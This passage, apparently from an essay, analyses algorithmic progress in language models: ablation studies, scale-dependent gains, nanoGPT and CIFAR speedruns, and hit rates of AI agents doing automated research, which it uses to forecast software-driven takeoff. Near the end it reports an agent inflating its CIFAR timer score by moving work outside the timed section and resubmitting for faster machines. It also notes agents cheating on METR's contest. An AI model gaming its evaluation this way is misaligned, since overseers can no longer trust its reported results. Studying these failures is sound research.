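The formula treats all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that they don't, and that developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. A developer with better methods may be able to beat its rivals with a smaller run. Better methods would then tend to appear in smaller models, and the fit would underestimate the effect of extra data. It would therefore overestimate algorithmic progress, which it measures as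 the extra data that would have brought the same improvement. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit would underestimate algorithmic progress instead.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year. When better methods tended to be paired with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5), the fitted estimate was 93% a year. When they tended to be paired with larger ones (+0.5), it was 16.5%. He warns that the size of these errors depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

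The published trend may be too fast. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put $\beta$, the benefit of extra data, at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. Halving the part of the loss that data can reduce takes about 6.5 times as much data if $\beta$ is 0.37, and about 33 million times as much if it is 0.04. Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. A rate nine times slower would shrink the 22,000-fold total to about threefold and cut any estimate of $r$ based on the published rate ninefold. Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

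Whitfill stresses that the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. One is that Ho and colleagues left the floor $E$ out of most of their fits. This lowers the fitted $\beta$ and the fitted effect of time in the same proportion, so their ratio, which gives the rate of progress, stays the same. They also report that including $E$ did not change their halving time. Ninefold is therefore probably too large a correction, though nobody has worked out the right one.

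### Taking a modern recipe apart

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how much compute each recipe gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they removed one component of the recipe, or swapped it for an older version, and measured how much more compute the recipe then needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
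|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of an older, simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary position embeddings instead of the 2017 method of encoding word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMS normalisation instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Each of these changes gave less than a twofold gain. The gains tended to be smaller than the inventors had reported, as we would expect from the winner's curse. For rotary embeddings, the inventors' results imply a gain of about 1.7 times, whereas a later test that Gundlach and colleagues cite found 1.1 to 1.3 times.

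The table can't give a hit rate. Gundlach and colleagues chose changes that the field had already adopted, so every row is a winner.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains at a loss of 5.3 because every version of the model could reach it. At that loss, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 0.5%. A change that helps a model this weak may have a larger or smaller effect in a model that people use.

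### Gains that don't multiply

If algorithmic changes worked independently, their combined gain would be the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reverting four components of a modern recipe at once, which gave a recipe close to the 2017 Transformer. On that assumption, the modern recipe should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the older one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern recipe with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer. The predicted gain was 21.7-fold, and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

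The size of the shortfall depends on the method. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs, they got 2.7, much closer to the prediction.

Combined gains may fall short of what ablations suggest because old components can perform worse in a new recipe than they did in the old one. Similarly, a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Suppose a recipe with two new components needs 10 units of compute, removing either one raises that to 20, and removing both raises it to 25. The ablations suggest that each component cuts compute by a factor of 2, or 4 together, but the two actually cut it by a factor of 2.5. A researcher who added one component to the old recipe would have measured a gain of only 1.25. Ablation therefore overstates the gains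 of components that depend on one another, and adding one component to an old recipe can understate them.

Results from other experiments differ on how large the shortfall is. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) added layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention (a faster way of running the attention step on a chip) to a baseline, first one at a time and then together, and found that their gains nearly multiplied. In a model of about 50 million parameters, the product of the separate gains was 3.65 and the combined gain was 3.48. In a model of about 110 million, the figures were 1.92 and 1.80.

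In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy question sets. With $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations of compute, the newer recipes were worth a factor of 3.7 and the newer text a factor of 12. They conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a text effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But they report that changing both together was worth 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. That is about a third of the 44 that multiplying 3.7 by 12 would give.

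When wins combine to give less than the product of their separate gains, a given amount of progress requires more of them. A 22,000-fold improvement takes 45 wins of 1.25x each if the gains multiply fully. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with the LSTM, the combined gain was about two-thirds of the predicted gain on a log scale, and at that rate the same improvement would take about 67 wins. For the changes made since 2017, the fraction was less than a quarter, which would raise the number to about 200.

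The teams that retested published modifications trained every model on the same text, so they could not have detected an improvement from better text, like the one found for text collections. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also note that most of the newer collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, so this kind of improvement draws on a limited supply of text.

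### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other work for three improvements they had not tested: mixture-of-experts designs (about 2), better data (about 3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6). Multiplied by their own 7.9, these give about 76, roughly 290 times smaller than the trend's 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale dependence, meaning that a change produces a larger gain in bigger training runs.

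They trained a series of Transformers and a series of LSTMs and fitted each with a curve,

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-a}$$

where $C$ is compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the floor. The exponent $a$ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to

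$$C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

where $C$ is now the compute that the Transformer uses. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. It was about sixfold at $10^{15}$ operations and would be in the hundreds or thousands for the largest runs of 2023.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. A rule published in 2020, known as Kaplan scaling after the paper's first author, put most of any extra compute into a larger model. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 divides it roughly equally between the two. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the benefit of switching, rather than training models to measure it. They found almost no gain at $10^{19}$ operations, a 3.7-fold gain at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, and larger gains in larger runs.

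At the compute used for leading models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 to everything else. These multiply to about 3,360, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the logarithm. Forethought argues that even this estimate may be too low, because it treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2. Two other studies found that this gain grows with compute, but they disagree about its size. One estimated a factor of 7 at $10^{22}$ operations, and the other a factor of 20 at only $10^{20}$.

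On this account, much of the smooth eight-month trend comes from a few large discoveries that developers got more out of each year by buying more chips, rather than from a steady flow of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can determine whether there is any progress. The same series of modern models improves by 63% a year when they compare it with LSTMs and by nothing when they compare it with ordinary Transformers.

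### How far the extrapolation stretches

The models in these experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used fewer than $10^{17}$ operations, so the figure for 2023 extrapolates the curves by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The current version of their paper gives 3,360, while an earlier version gave 6,930.

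The LSTM may also be a weak baseline. Researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers well and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, or even change how the gap grows with compute.

Sanderson and colleagues offer some direct but limited evidence of scale dependence. They tested two changes to attention that they expected to help mainly in large models. Both hurt the 50-million-parameter model, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, and were close to neutral at 110 million, with gains of 0.93 and 0.96. However, the losses they list for the larger model are lower than the baseline's for both changes, which by their own definition should give gains above 1. Changes they had classed as equally useful at every size became less useful in the larger model. The gain from the combination with layer normalisation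 and rotary embeddings fell from 3.5 to 1.8.

Scale dependence doesn't explain everything that has happened since, either. According to Epoch AI's essay, models became more capable over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily. He guesses that software now improves about tenfold a year, counting improvements made after the main training run, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

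### What a small retest can miss

If a few large wins produce most of the progress, a retest of a few dozen ideas will usually contain none of them. Suppose one idea in 500 brings a very large gain. The chance that 70 ideas chosen at random include none is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{70} \approx 0.87$$

The two Transformer retests covered 70 variants, 51 in 2021 and 19 in 2026. A researcher would need about 1,500 random trials for a 95% chance of at least one large win. Finding none in 70 trials is consistent with any rate of large wins up to about 4%.

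The omission can badly distort an estimate of the average gain. Suppose one idea in ten gives a 1.05x gain, one in 500 gives a 100x gain, and the gains multiply. In 500 trials, the fifty small wins multiply to about 11x, and the single large win gives 100x. A retest of 70 ideas would rarely come close to the true average gain per trial, measured in logarithms. It would understate that average about threefold if it included no large win and overstate it about fivefold if it included one.

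Both retests also covered only changes to the Transformer, so neither could have included a complete replacement for it. Some large gains look small in the models that outsiders can afford to test. The 2026 retest used about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations for each of its smaller models. At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues' formula puts the gain from the Chinchilla rule at a factor of about 1.3, so it would look like another minor improvement.

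The Transformer itself was easier to spot because it had a sixfold advantage over the LSTM at only $10^{15}$ operations. The two largest known gains therefore give conflicting evidence about whether small experiments can find the next one.

### Two readings of the remaining supply

The remaining improvements may be mostly small tricks. There may be a great many of them, and the retests are a reasonable guide to how often they work. But a laboratory that combined them would gain less than their separate results suggest.

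If most of the gains come from rare large wins instead, a long list of small changes, whether failed or successful, is weak evidence about the remaining supply. The historical rate of large wins doesn't help much either, because it is based on only two in eleven years. If large wins arrive at random, that count is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.25 to 7 per eleven years.

Scale dependence matters most for a software-driven takeoff, where the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought's essay uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, in which efficiency improved 21,400-fold by 2025 with growing compute but only 155-fold with compute held at $10^{18}$ operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months with fixed compute, and even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer. If past trends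 continue, progress should be slower on fixed chips.

The essay also gives a reason to raise the estimate, though no data support it. If larger runs make new kinds of improvement possible, past experience is a poor guide to how many are available at an untried scale. If a takeoff began when training runs used $10^{32}$ operations, there might be many useful algorithms to find that would be useless at $10^{27}$. Large runs would also make such algorithms easier to recognise, since even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin today.

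Researchers have developed many useful ideas without large runs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or under a limit of eight high-end chips. The list includes only innovations that developers adopted, so it leaves out the compute used on ideas that failed. It also counts all innovations equally, so the half that needed little compute could include most of the small gains and few of the large ones.

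## What automated search finds, and at what cost

Barnett's list, like the retests, covers only ideas that somebody thought worth publishing or adopting. An AI agent that runs its own experiments can supply some of the missing ones, because its software logs every run, including the failures. Most public examples come from speedruns, which are contests to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible.

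### A contest that lists only its winners

In the nanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, contestants race to train a language model of about 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen web text, which means it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 4%. Contestants may change almost anything in the recipe, but not the chips or the target. Whoever beats the record publishes the code, and the next contestant starts from it.

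According to METR's April 2026 note, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. The average record increased the speed by about 5%. METR classified each record by the origin of its idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. One contributor gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software tool.

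The early contestants were mostly catching up with published research, so this is weaker evidence for many cheap improvements than it looks. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention (the Muon optimiser), compared with a third of the later ones.

This list also omits the ideas that people or agents tried without success, as METR notes. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human, but nobody has disclosed how many attempts those agents made, how much compute they used or how closely people directed them.

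### The human cost of a 1% gain

In July 2026, METR asked two prolific contestants how long they had spent on six of their records, to recover some of the missing data on effort. The six took about 142 hours and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR combined these answers with an AI model's estimates for the other records and settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

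Both contestants had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them tried about 30 ideas over three days, and the only success was a change called paired-head attention, which made training 3.1% faster. He estimated that the whole effort took 28 hours, or about an hour per idea. Each contestant had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

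Even these figures are subject to survivorship bias, because METR asked only about work that ended in a record. Two weeks of failed ideas would be left out unless the contestant counted them toward a later record. METR estimates that all the records took about 1,650 hours of work, which excludes about 500 hours that one contestant reported spending on general thinking and discussion over the year. Including those hours would raise the total by about 30%.

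People who entered and never set a record are missing too. Ten of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the speed-up, which METR takes as some reassurance that there is no large pool of unseen competitors. But all 38 had set at least one record, so the figure is little evidence about the people who set none.

METR's most surprising result is that the cost of a 1% gain hardly changed while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. If the supply of ideas were running low, the cost should have risen. The contestants thought that better tools and intuition had offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The evidence for a steady cost is weak, though, because it depends heavily on an AI model's rough estimates of human effort from finished code. For one record, the model's estimate was about 7 hours, while the contestant remembered 40. METR also doubts that the cost would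 stay level over a wider range.

### Agents on the same contest

METR then gave six AI models the code for record 78 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, counting chips and the cost of running the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR reran their final recipes, because the agents had kept lucky runs. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. During the runs, the gains from the separate changes in those two recipes had appeared to add up to about 2% and 1.7%.

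METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same gain. On a smaller budget, the agent would achieve more. Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300 and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. These figures leave out human failures that nobody recorded, which makes the agents look worse than they are. If a 1% gain really costs people $10,000, for example, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400.

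The number of attempts is also known for GPT-5.5's run, which produced about 650 variants of the recipe. METR lists five main changes in the result, a hit rate of 0.8%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted four of the five and rejected one as too closely fitted to the exact target.

Assuming that GPT-5.5 used its whole budget, each variant cost about $15, while each of the human contestant's 30 ideas cost about $140 in labour. But the human's one success gave a 3.1% gain, and GPT-5.5's five changes together gave about 1%, so each 1% gain cost about $1,400 for the human and about $10,000 for GPT-5.5. This comparison uses only one person's successful work over Christmas and one agent run. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it also found that cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the agents' final gains,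 because the gains levelled off.

Most of GPT-5.5's variants tried different values for the same few settings. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", which the contest would accept but which would help less with other models. But he admired one change, a faster way of loading the training text, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timing of each training step.

### Karpathy's loop

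The best-known automated search is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released in March 2026. An AI agent edits a single file of about 630 lines that contains the whole training recipe for a small language model, trains the model for a fixed time, and checks one score. The agent keeps the change if the score improved and discards it otherwise, then tries another.

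Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a hit rate of 2.9%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The tutorial *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* gives the training times as 2.02 hours before the changes and 1.80 hours after. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each cut training time by about 0.6%.

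The result on the larger model is stronger evidence than a score on the small one would be, because it tests whether the gains transfer. But Karpathy tested the 20 changes together, so a few may have supplied most of the gain while others had no effect or even hurt performance.

Other sessions had different hit rates. A chart from Karpathy's code repository, reproduced by the website Garry's List, covers 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15 (18%). Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, said that 37 experiments overnight had improved one of his company's models by 19%, but Kahn does not report how many of them worked.

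A short session may end before the easy improvements run out. If the two-day search had started like the short one, with 15 successes in the first 83 experiments, it would have found only five more in the remaining 617, a success rate of 0.8%. The two searches may have started from different recipes, so this only illustrates how much the average success rate can differ from the rate late in a search.

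The keeping rule also lets some useless changes through. Suppose that every change is useless, so that the scores differ only by chance, and that the agent keeps a change whenever its score is the best so far. The first experiment has to beat one earlier score, the baseline, which it does half the time. The second has to be the best of three, and so on. After $n$ experiments the agent will have kept, on average,

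$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

changes. That is about 4 for 83 experiments and about 6 for 700. Luck could therefore account for up to a quarter of the short session's 15 successes and nearly a third of the long session's 20. The true shares are probably lower, because each real improvement raises the score that a useless change has to beat. An agent that repeated promising runs before accepting them would also keep fewer.

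Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that automatically vary a model's design and settings. He replied that those searches were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. Even so, an older program could have found some of the changes on the repository's chart, such as raising one learning rate from 0.6 to 0.8 and a constant in the position encoding from 10,000 to 50,000. The 18% is therefore partly the success rate of adjusting numbers in a recipe that nobody had fully tuned.

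### Ten thousand runs for sixty steps

The largest published search comes from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research. The search used a different track of the nanoGPT speedrun, which fixes the model and data and lets contestants change only the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the starting parameters and a few related settings. The score is the number of training steps.

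Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, that worked on the speedrun for two weeks. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 hours. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the best human recipe.

That comes to 167 runs and 233 chip-hours for each step saved. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the whole search cost $42,000, or $700 a step. These per-step figures are too high because they attribute all the work to the last 60 steps, and the agents started much further back. The first session's goal was to beat 3,500 steps. Spreading the work over the 570 steps from there to 2,930 gives about 25 chip-hours a step. That is too low, because the agents borrowed many of their improvements from human contestants.

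Prime Intellect tested how much the agents depended on borrowed ideas. In one session it required every idea to pass a novelty check, and none of the agents' ideas beat the baseline. In the other sessions the agents could read contestants' public code. Claude's best recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had published. Claude found Contra-Muon only after the researchers restarted the agent, because neither agent reliably checked for new postings during a run.

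An agent's log can be complete and still leave out much of the effort behind its results, because it records the agent's own failures but not those of the people whose ideas it used. METR's estimates for human contestants give a rough idea of how much effort is missing. An idea copied from elsewhere took about two hours of work per 1% gain, and an original one took about eight times as long.

Prime Intellect doesn't report how many changes the agents kept, but it has published the logs, so someone could count them. Claude's final recipe includes about nine changes, or one for every 1,100 runs. This is a crude hit rate because two agents made the 10,000 runs over several sessions, many runs repeated the same recipe to average out chance, and the agents also adopted changes that they later replaced.

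The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any, and some of the components they had accepted made the recipe worse. In the last session, Prime Intellect had Claude remove each component in turn and readjust some of the settings. This saved about 20 steps, a third of the 60-step lead. All such pruning used about 5% of the runs, so each of those 20 steps took at most 25 runs, compared with an average of 167 per step for the whole lead.

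### Good ideas that agents threw away

Some failures in the same logs probably should not count against the methods tested. When the agents tried a new optimiser, they did not always readjust the learning rate first, so a good method could look bad. In the first session they gave up on SOAP, an optimiser that adapts each update using statistics about earlier ones. By the last session, both agents' best recipes used SOAP for part of the network. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had fallen, which is the kind of unfair comparison Kaddour and colleagues had warned about.

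Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a larger study, followed in August. It covered 153 runs with 18 AI models, and each run used eight H200 chips and had no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim, still awaiting confirmation, was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in 8.7 days, using roughly 1,700 chip-hours, or 3 for each step saved, far less than in May. However, the first steps below an ordinary baseline are easier to save, and this figure leaves out the other 152 runs. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising after about 24 hours.

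None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models proposed similar improvements, and their results differed mostly because of how they handled experiments. Weaker models rejected whole families of methods after a single run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Scaling errors in its own code twice led Grok 4.5 to discard row normalisation, which had given Claude a modest gain in May.

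Kimi K3 did better with SOAP. Its first attempt ended with a loss of 4.79, against about 3.31 for the recipe it already had. A gap that large suggested a bug, so Kimi ran SOAP in isolation on a tiny test problem and found that the updates pointed almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error. After Kimi fixed this, the loss fell to 3.57, and it rejected SOAP again. This time it had tested the method properly, but only in one recipe. SOAP had been good enough to include in the May recipes when it handled just part of the network.

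DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped another optimiser after its small-scale simulation crashed, without ever training a language model with it. A log might list Grok's, Kimi's and DeepSeek's abandoned ideas as three failures, but only Kimi's second test gives much evidence about whether the idea works. Nobody has measured what share of the failures in these logs give as little evidence as the other two. Until somebody does, the logged hit rate is a lower limit on the share of ideas that could have worked.

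### Measuring the noise

The better agents also measured how much luck affected their results. In the August study, an agent could claim a record only if its average loss over eight runs fell below 3.27859, a little under the official target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a result would pass by luck alone about one time in a thousand, which implies that the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013.

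Prime Intellect had told the agents roughly how noisy the results were, but its estimate was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. This doesn't prove that measuring the noise improved the results, because the most capable models may have been better at everything. In 42 runs, the agent also found that two runs with the same recipe and seed end at slightly different losses, because the chips' calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on one shared seed can reveal a smaller difference without more runs.

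The model ranking is noisy. Two runs with the same model and software ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. *The Life of a Negative Result*, a commentary on the study, points out that 16 of the 18 gaps between neighbours in the ranking are no larger than that. Fable 5's lead of 194 steps is the clear exception.

### Changes that help only together

When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs. Some pairs improved the recipe even though each change made it worse on its own, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Opus 5 set a record by returning to a setting it had already tried to tune, after other parts of the recipe had changed. Kimi K3 deleted two components from an earlier record because a new form of normalisation had made them useless.

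These results make failures hard to count, because an idea that fails today may succeed after the recipe changes. There are also many more combinations to test than single ideas, since 50 changes form 1,225 pairs. Testing changes one at a time probably misses some improvements, but an agent that tried every pair would need about 25 times as many trials as one that tried each change once. Fable 5's approach was practical only because each trial took little compute.

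### An old trick in a different contest

In the CIFAR speedrun, contestants train a network to recognise small photographs in ten categories with 94% accuracy on one A100 chip. The record stood at 1.98 seconds when researchers gave the task to three AI models in 2026. Each model had five attempts, with up to 100 million tokens of reading and writing per attempt and no internet access. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. When they started from an older, slower recipe, they mostly shortened the training schedule and adjusted settings.

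Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds, a 7.6% improvement. Its main idea was to train on pictures shrunk to 24 pixels wide, then 28, then the full 32. Smaller pictures carry less information but make the early steps much faster. Contestants had long done this in speedruns on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, but no published CIFAR record had used it. Four of Fable 5's five attempts included some form of it.

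People who expect a large overhang predict finds like this one, in which an agent with broad knowledge applies a familiar trick from a related area. But the CIFAR records list only successes, so a contestant may have already tried the trick, made a mistake and dropped it. Few people work on the contest, so a gap in its recipe is weak evidence of gaps in the recipes that large companies use.

In one attempt, Opus 4.8 also listed shrunken images as a possible improvement, but it dropped the idea before running any experiments because it wrongly concluded that an existing fast recipe already used them. Even a complete log of trials would not include an idea dropped this way.

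Fable 5 also found ways to improve the score without improving the training. The contest's timer showed a 22% gain over the record, about three times the gain that an audit confirmed. Fable 5 had moved image preparation outside the timed part of the run and left the chip idle for 60 seconds beforehand so that the chip would run faster. In some attempts it resubmitted the same recipe to try to get a faster machine. An agent that raises its score in these ways adds to the bias that Ioannidis called $u$.

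Careful rules can limit cheating by agents. METR had to redesign its adaptation of the nanoGPT contest after agents tried to cheat on early versions. In the August study, Prime Intellect fixed the seeds and checked claims with a program that the agents couldn't alter. Hundreds of hourly audits found no cheating.

### What the hit rates measure

The available rates differ by a factor of 200, largely because people count different things as a trial.

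| Search | What counts as a trial | Trials | Successes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contestant, paired-head attention | An idea | About 30 | 1 | 3% |
| Autoresearch, short session | An experiment | 83 | 15 | 18% |
| Autoresearch, two days | An experiment | About 700 | 20 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in METR's test | A variant of the recipe | About 650 | 5 | 0.8% |
| Claude and Codex, May 2026 | A training run | About 10,000 | About 9 | 0.09% |

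The trials are also not independent. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to build the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes. More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries in eight weeks, and nearly all of them mentioned using AI agents. Many entries were small changes to the current leaders, so the contest explored far fewer than 2,000 ideas. When an entry that broke the rules scored well, other agents sometimes copied it and continued in the same invalid direction.

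The speedrun scores also reward changes that would be of little use elsewhere. Prime Intellect's May recipes use a learning rate schedule of about 3,050 steps, but the run stops about 130 steps earlier, as soon as the loss reaches the target. This helps a contestant who only has to reach a particular loss once, but a company that wants the best model for a given budget would have no reason to stop there.

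The optimiser track has no time limit, so a recipe can win by taking fewer steps but doing more calculation in each. The cut from 2,990 to 2,930 steps therefore didn't necessarily reduce compute, and may not be an algorithmic improvement. The wall-clock track avoids this problem because extra calculation adds to the measured time.

The starting point shifts the rates in the other direction. People had been improving the nanoGPT recipe for almost two years before METR's agents started on it, and at least one of the earlier records was largely an agent's work. The remaining gains were small enough that noise could hide them. Laboratories also start from well-tuned recipes, so in this respect METR's 0.8% may be a better guide than autoresearch's 18%.

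The biggest difference is the cost of a trial. At record 78, a full run took about 86 seconds on eight chips, or 0.2 chip-hours, which costs less than a dollar at $3 per chip-hour. METR notes that researchers may not be able to judge some changes to the largest models until they have spent millions of dollars on training. Agents can run thousands of cheap trials, but the results matter for large models only if improvements in small runs carry over. Muon's did, and it was used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but humans invented it. None of the agents' changes in these studies has a comparable record.

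Rates measured on one generation of AI models also go out of date quickly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that leading models struggled to rebuild improvements to nanoGPT that people had already made, even with detailed hints. In their first 24 hours in the August 2026 study, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the baseline and the best human claim, and Fable 5 closed 41%. Progress on the full contest looks much slower. Prime Intellect cites a benchmark by the company Intology in which agents given 2.7 days on eight chips recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months.

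## From a hit rate to a forecast of supply and takeoff speed

The searches described so far had hit rates that differ by a factor of 200, and a forecaster has to decide what to do with such a number. It is one of four that together determine a year's progress:

$$g = N \times h \times w \times s$$

Here $g$ is the yearly growth in the logarithm of software efficiency and $N$ is the number of trials in the year. As before, $h$ is the hit rate and $w$ is the logarithm of a typical win's gain. The share of those gains that remains when researchers combine them is $s$.

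Suppose that efficiency triples every year ($g$ is about 1.1), a typical win is 1.25x ($w$ = 0.22), and two-thirds of the gain remains when wins are combined. The field needs about 7.4 wins a year. Finding them takes 74 trials at a hit rate of 10%, 740 at 1% and 7,400 at 0.1%. Extrapolating the threefold trend gives the same answer in all three cases, just as the estimate of $r$ did not depend on the level of the hit rate.

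If the number of trials is known, a lower hit rate means larger wins instead. With 500 trials a year, a hit rate of 10% gives 50 wins averaging 1.03x, and a hit rate of 1% gives five wins averaging 1.39x. The expected progress is the same, but the forecast should be less certain with five wins. If wins arrive at random, the yearly count typically varies by about 14% when the average is 50 and by about 45% when it is five.

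A forecast built from a list of famous tricks is much more fragile. In the earlier invented example, the hit rate was 10% of published ideas but only 0.5% of those tested. A forecaster who applies the 10% rate to 1,000 new trials by AI researchers predicts 100 wins and a roughly three-million-fold efficiency gain. At 0.5%, the same trials yield five wins and a gain of about 2.1-fold. An error in the hit rate changes the forecast this much because the forecaster multiplies that rate by a number of future trials that no past rate of progress constrains.

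Even the trend forecast assumes that the product of the four numbers stays the same. If the number of trials has doubled every year while the hit rate halved, progress has been steady, but it will slow once the number of trials stops growing. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of trials could stop growing early in a takeoff.

### How many wins are left

Suppose that a laboratory has a complete log, and that its hit rate was 10% around trial 200 and 5% around trial 400. The laboratory may be working through a fixed pool of good ideas, so that its chance of finding another falls in proportion to the number left. The hit rate then halves every 200 trials:

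$$h(n) = 0.2 \times 2^{-n/200}$$

Adding up this rate over every trial after the 400th gives $0.05 \times 200/\ln 2$, or about 14 wins, which is the entire remaining supply.

The same two measurements fit a hit rate that falls in inverse proportion to the number of trials, $h(n) = 20/n$. The number of wins between trial $a$ and trial $b$ is then $20\ln(b/a)$. The next 1,600 trials yield about 32 wins, and the 8,000 after those yield another 32. Each win takes more trials than the last, but the supply is unlimited. If every win is 1.25x and the gains multiply fully, 14 wins make software about 25 times as efficient and 32 make it about 1,300 times as efficient.

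The two models also give different takeoff forecasts. The formula $r = nhw$ gives an $r$ of about 4.5 at trial 400 under both models. Under the $1/n$ model $r$ stays there, so a software-driven takeoff would keep accelerating, but under the exponential model $r$ falls below 1 at about trial 1,130 and progress then slows down.

More trials would eventually separate the models, but not quickly:

| Trials | Wins if the hit rate decays exponentially | Wins if it falls as $1/n$ |
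|---|---|---|
| 401 to 800 | 11 | 14 |
| 801 to 1,600 | 3 | 14 |
| 1,601 to 3,200 | 0.2 | 14 |

A count of 14 typically varies by three or four through chance, so the next 400 trials would not settle the matter, but the 800 after those probably would. The laboratory would therefore need a log about four times as long as its current one. The same kind of researcher would have to propose ideas throughout, because a new AI model could change the hit rate for unrelated reasons.

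Even the apparent fall from 10% to 5% may be luck. If each figure comes from 100 trials, the laboratory saw ten wins and then five, and a constant hit rate would produce a drop at least that large about 15% of the time.

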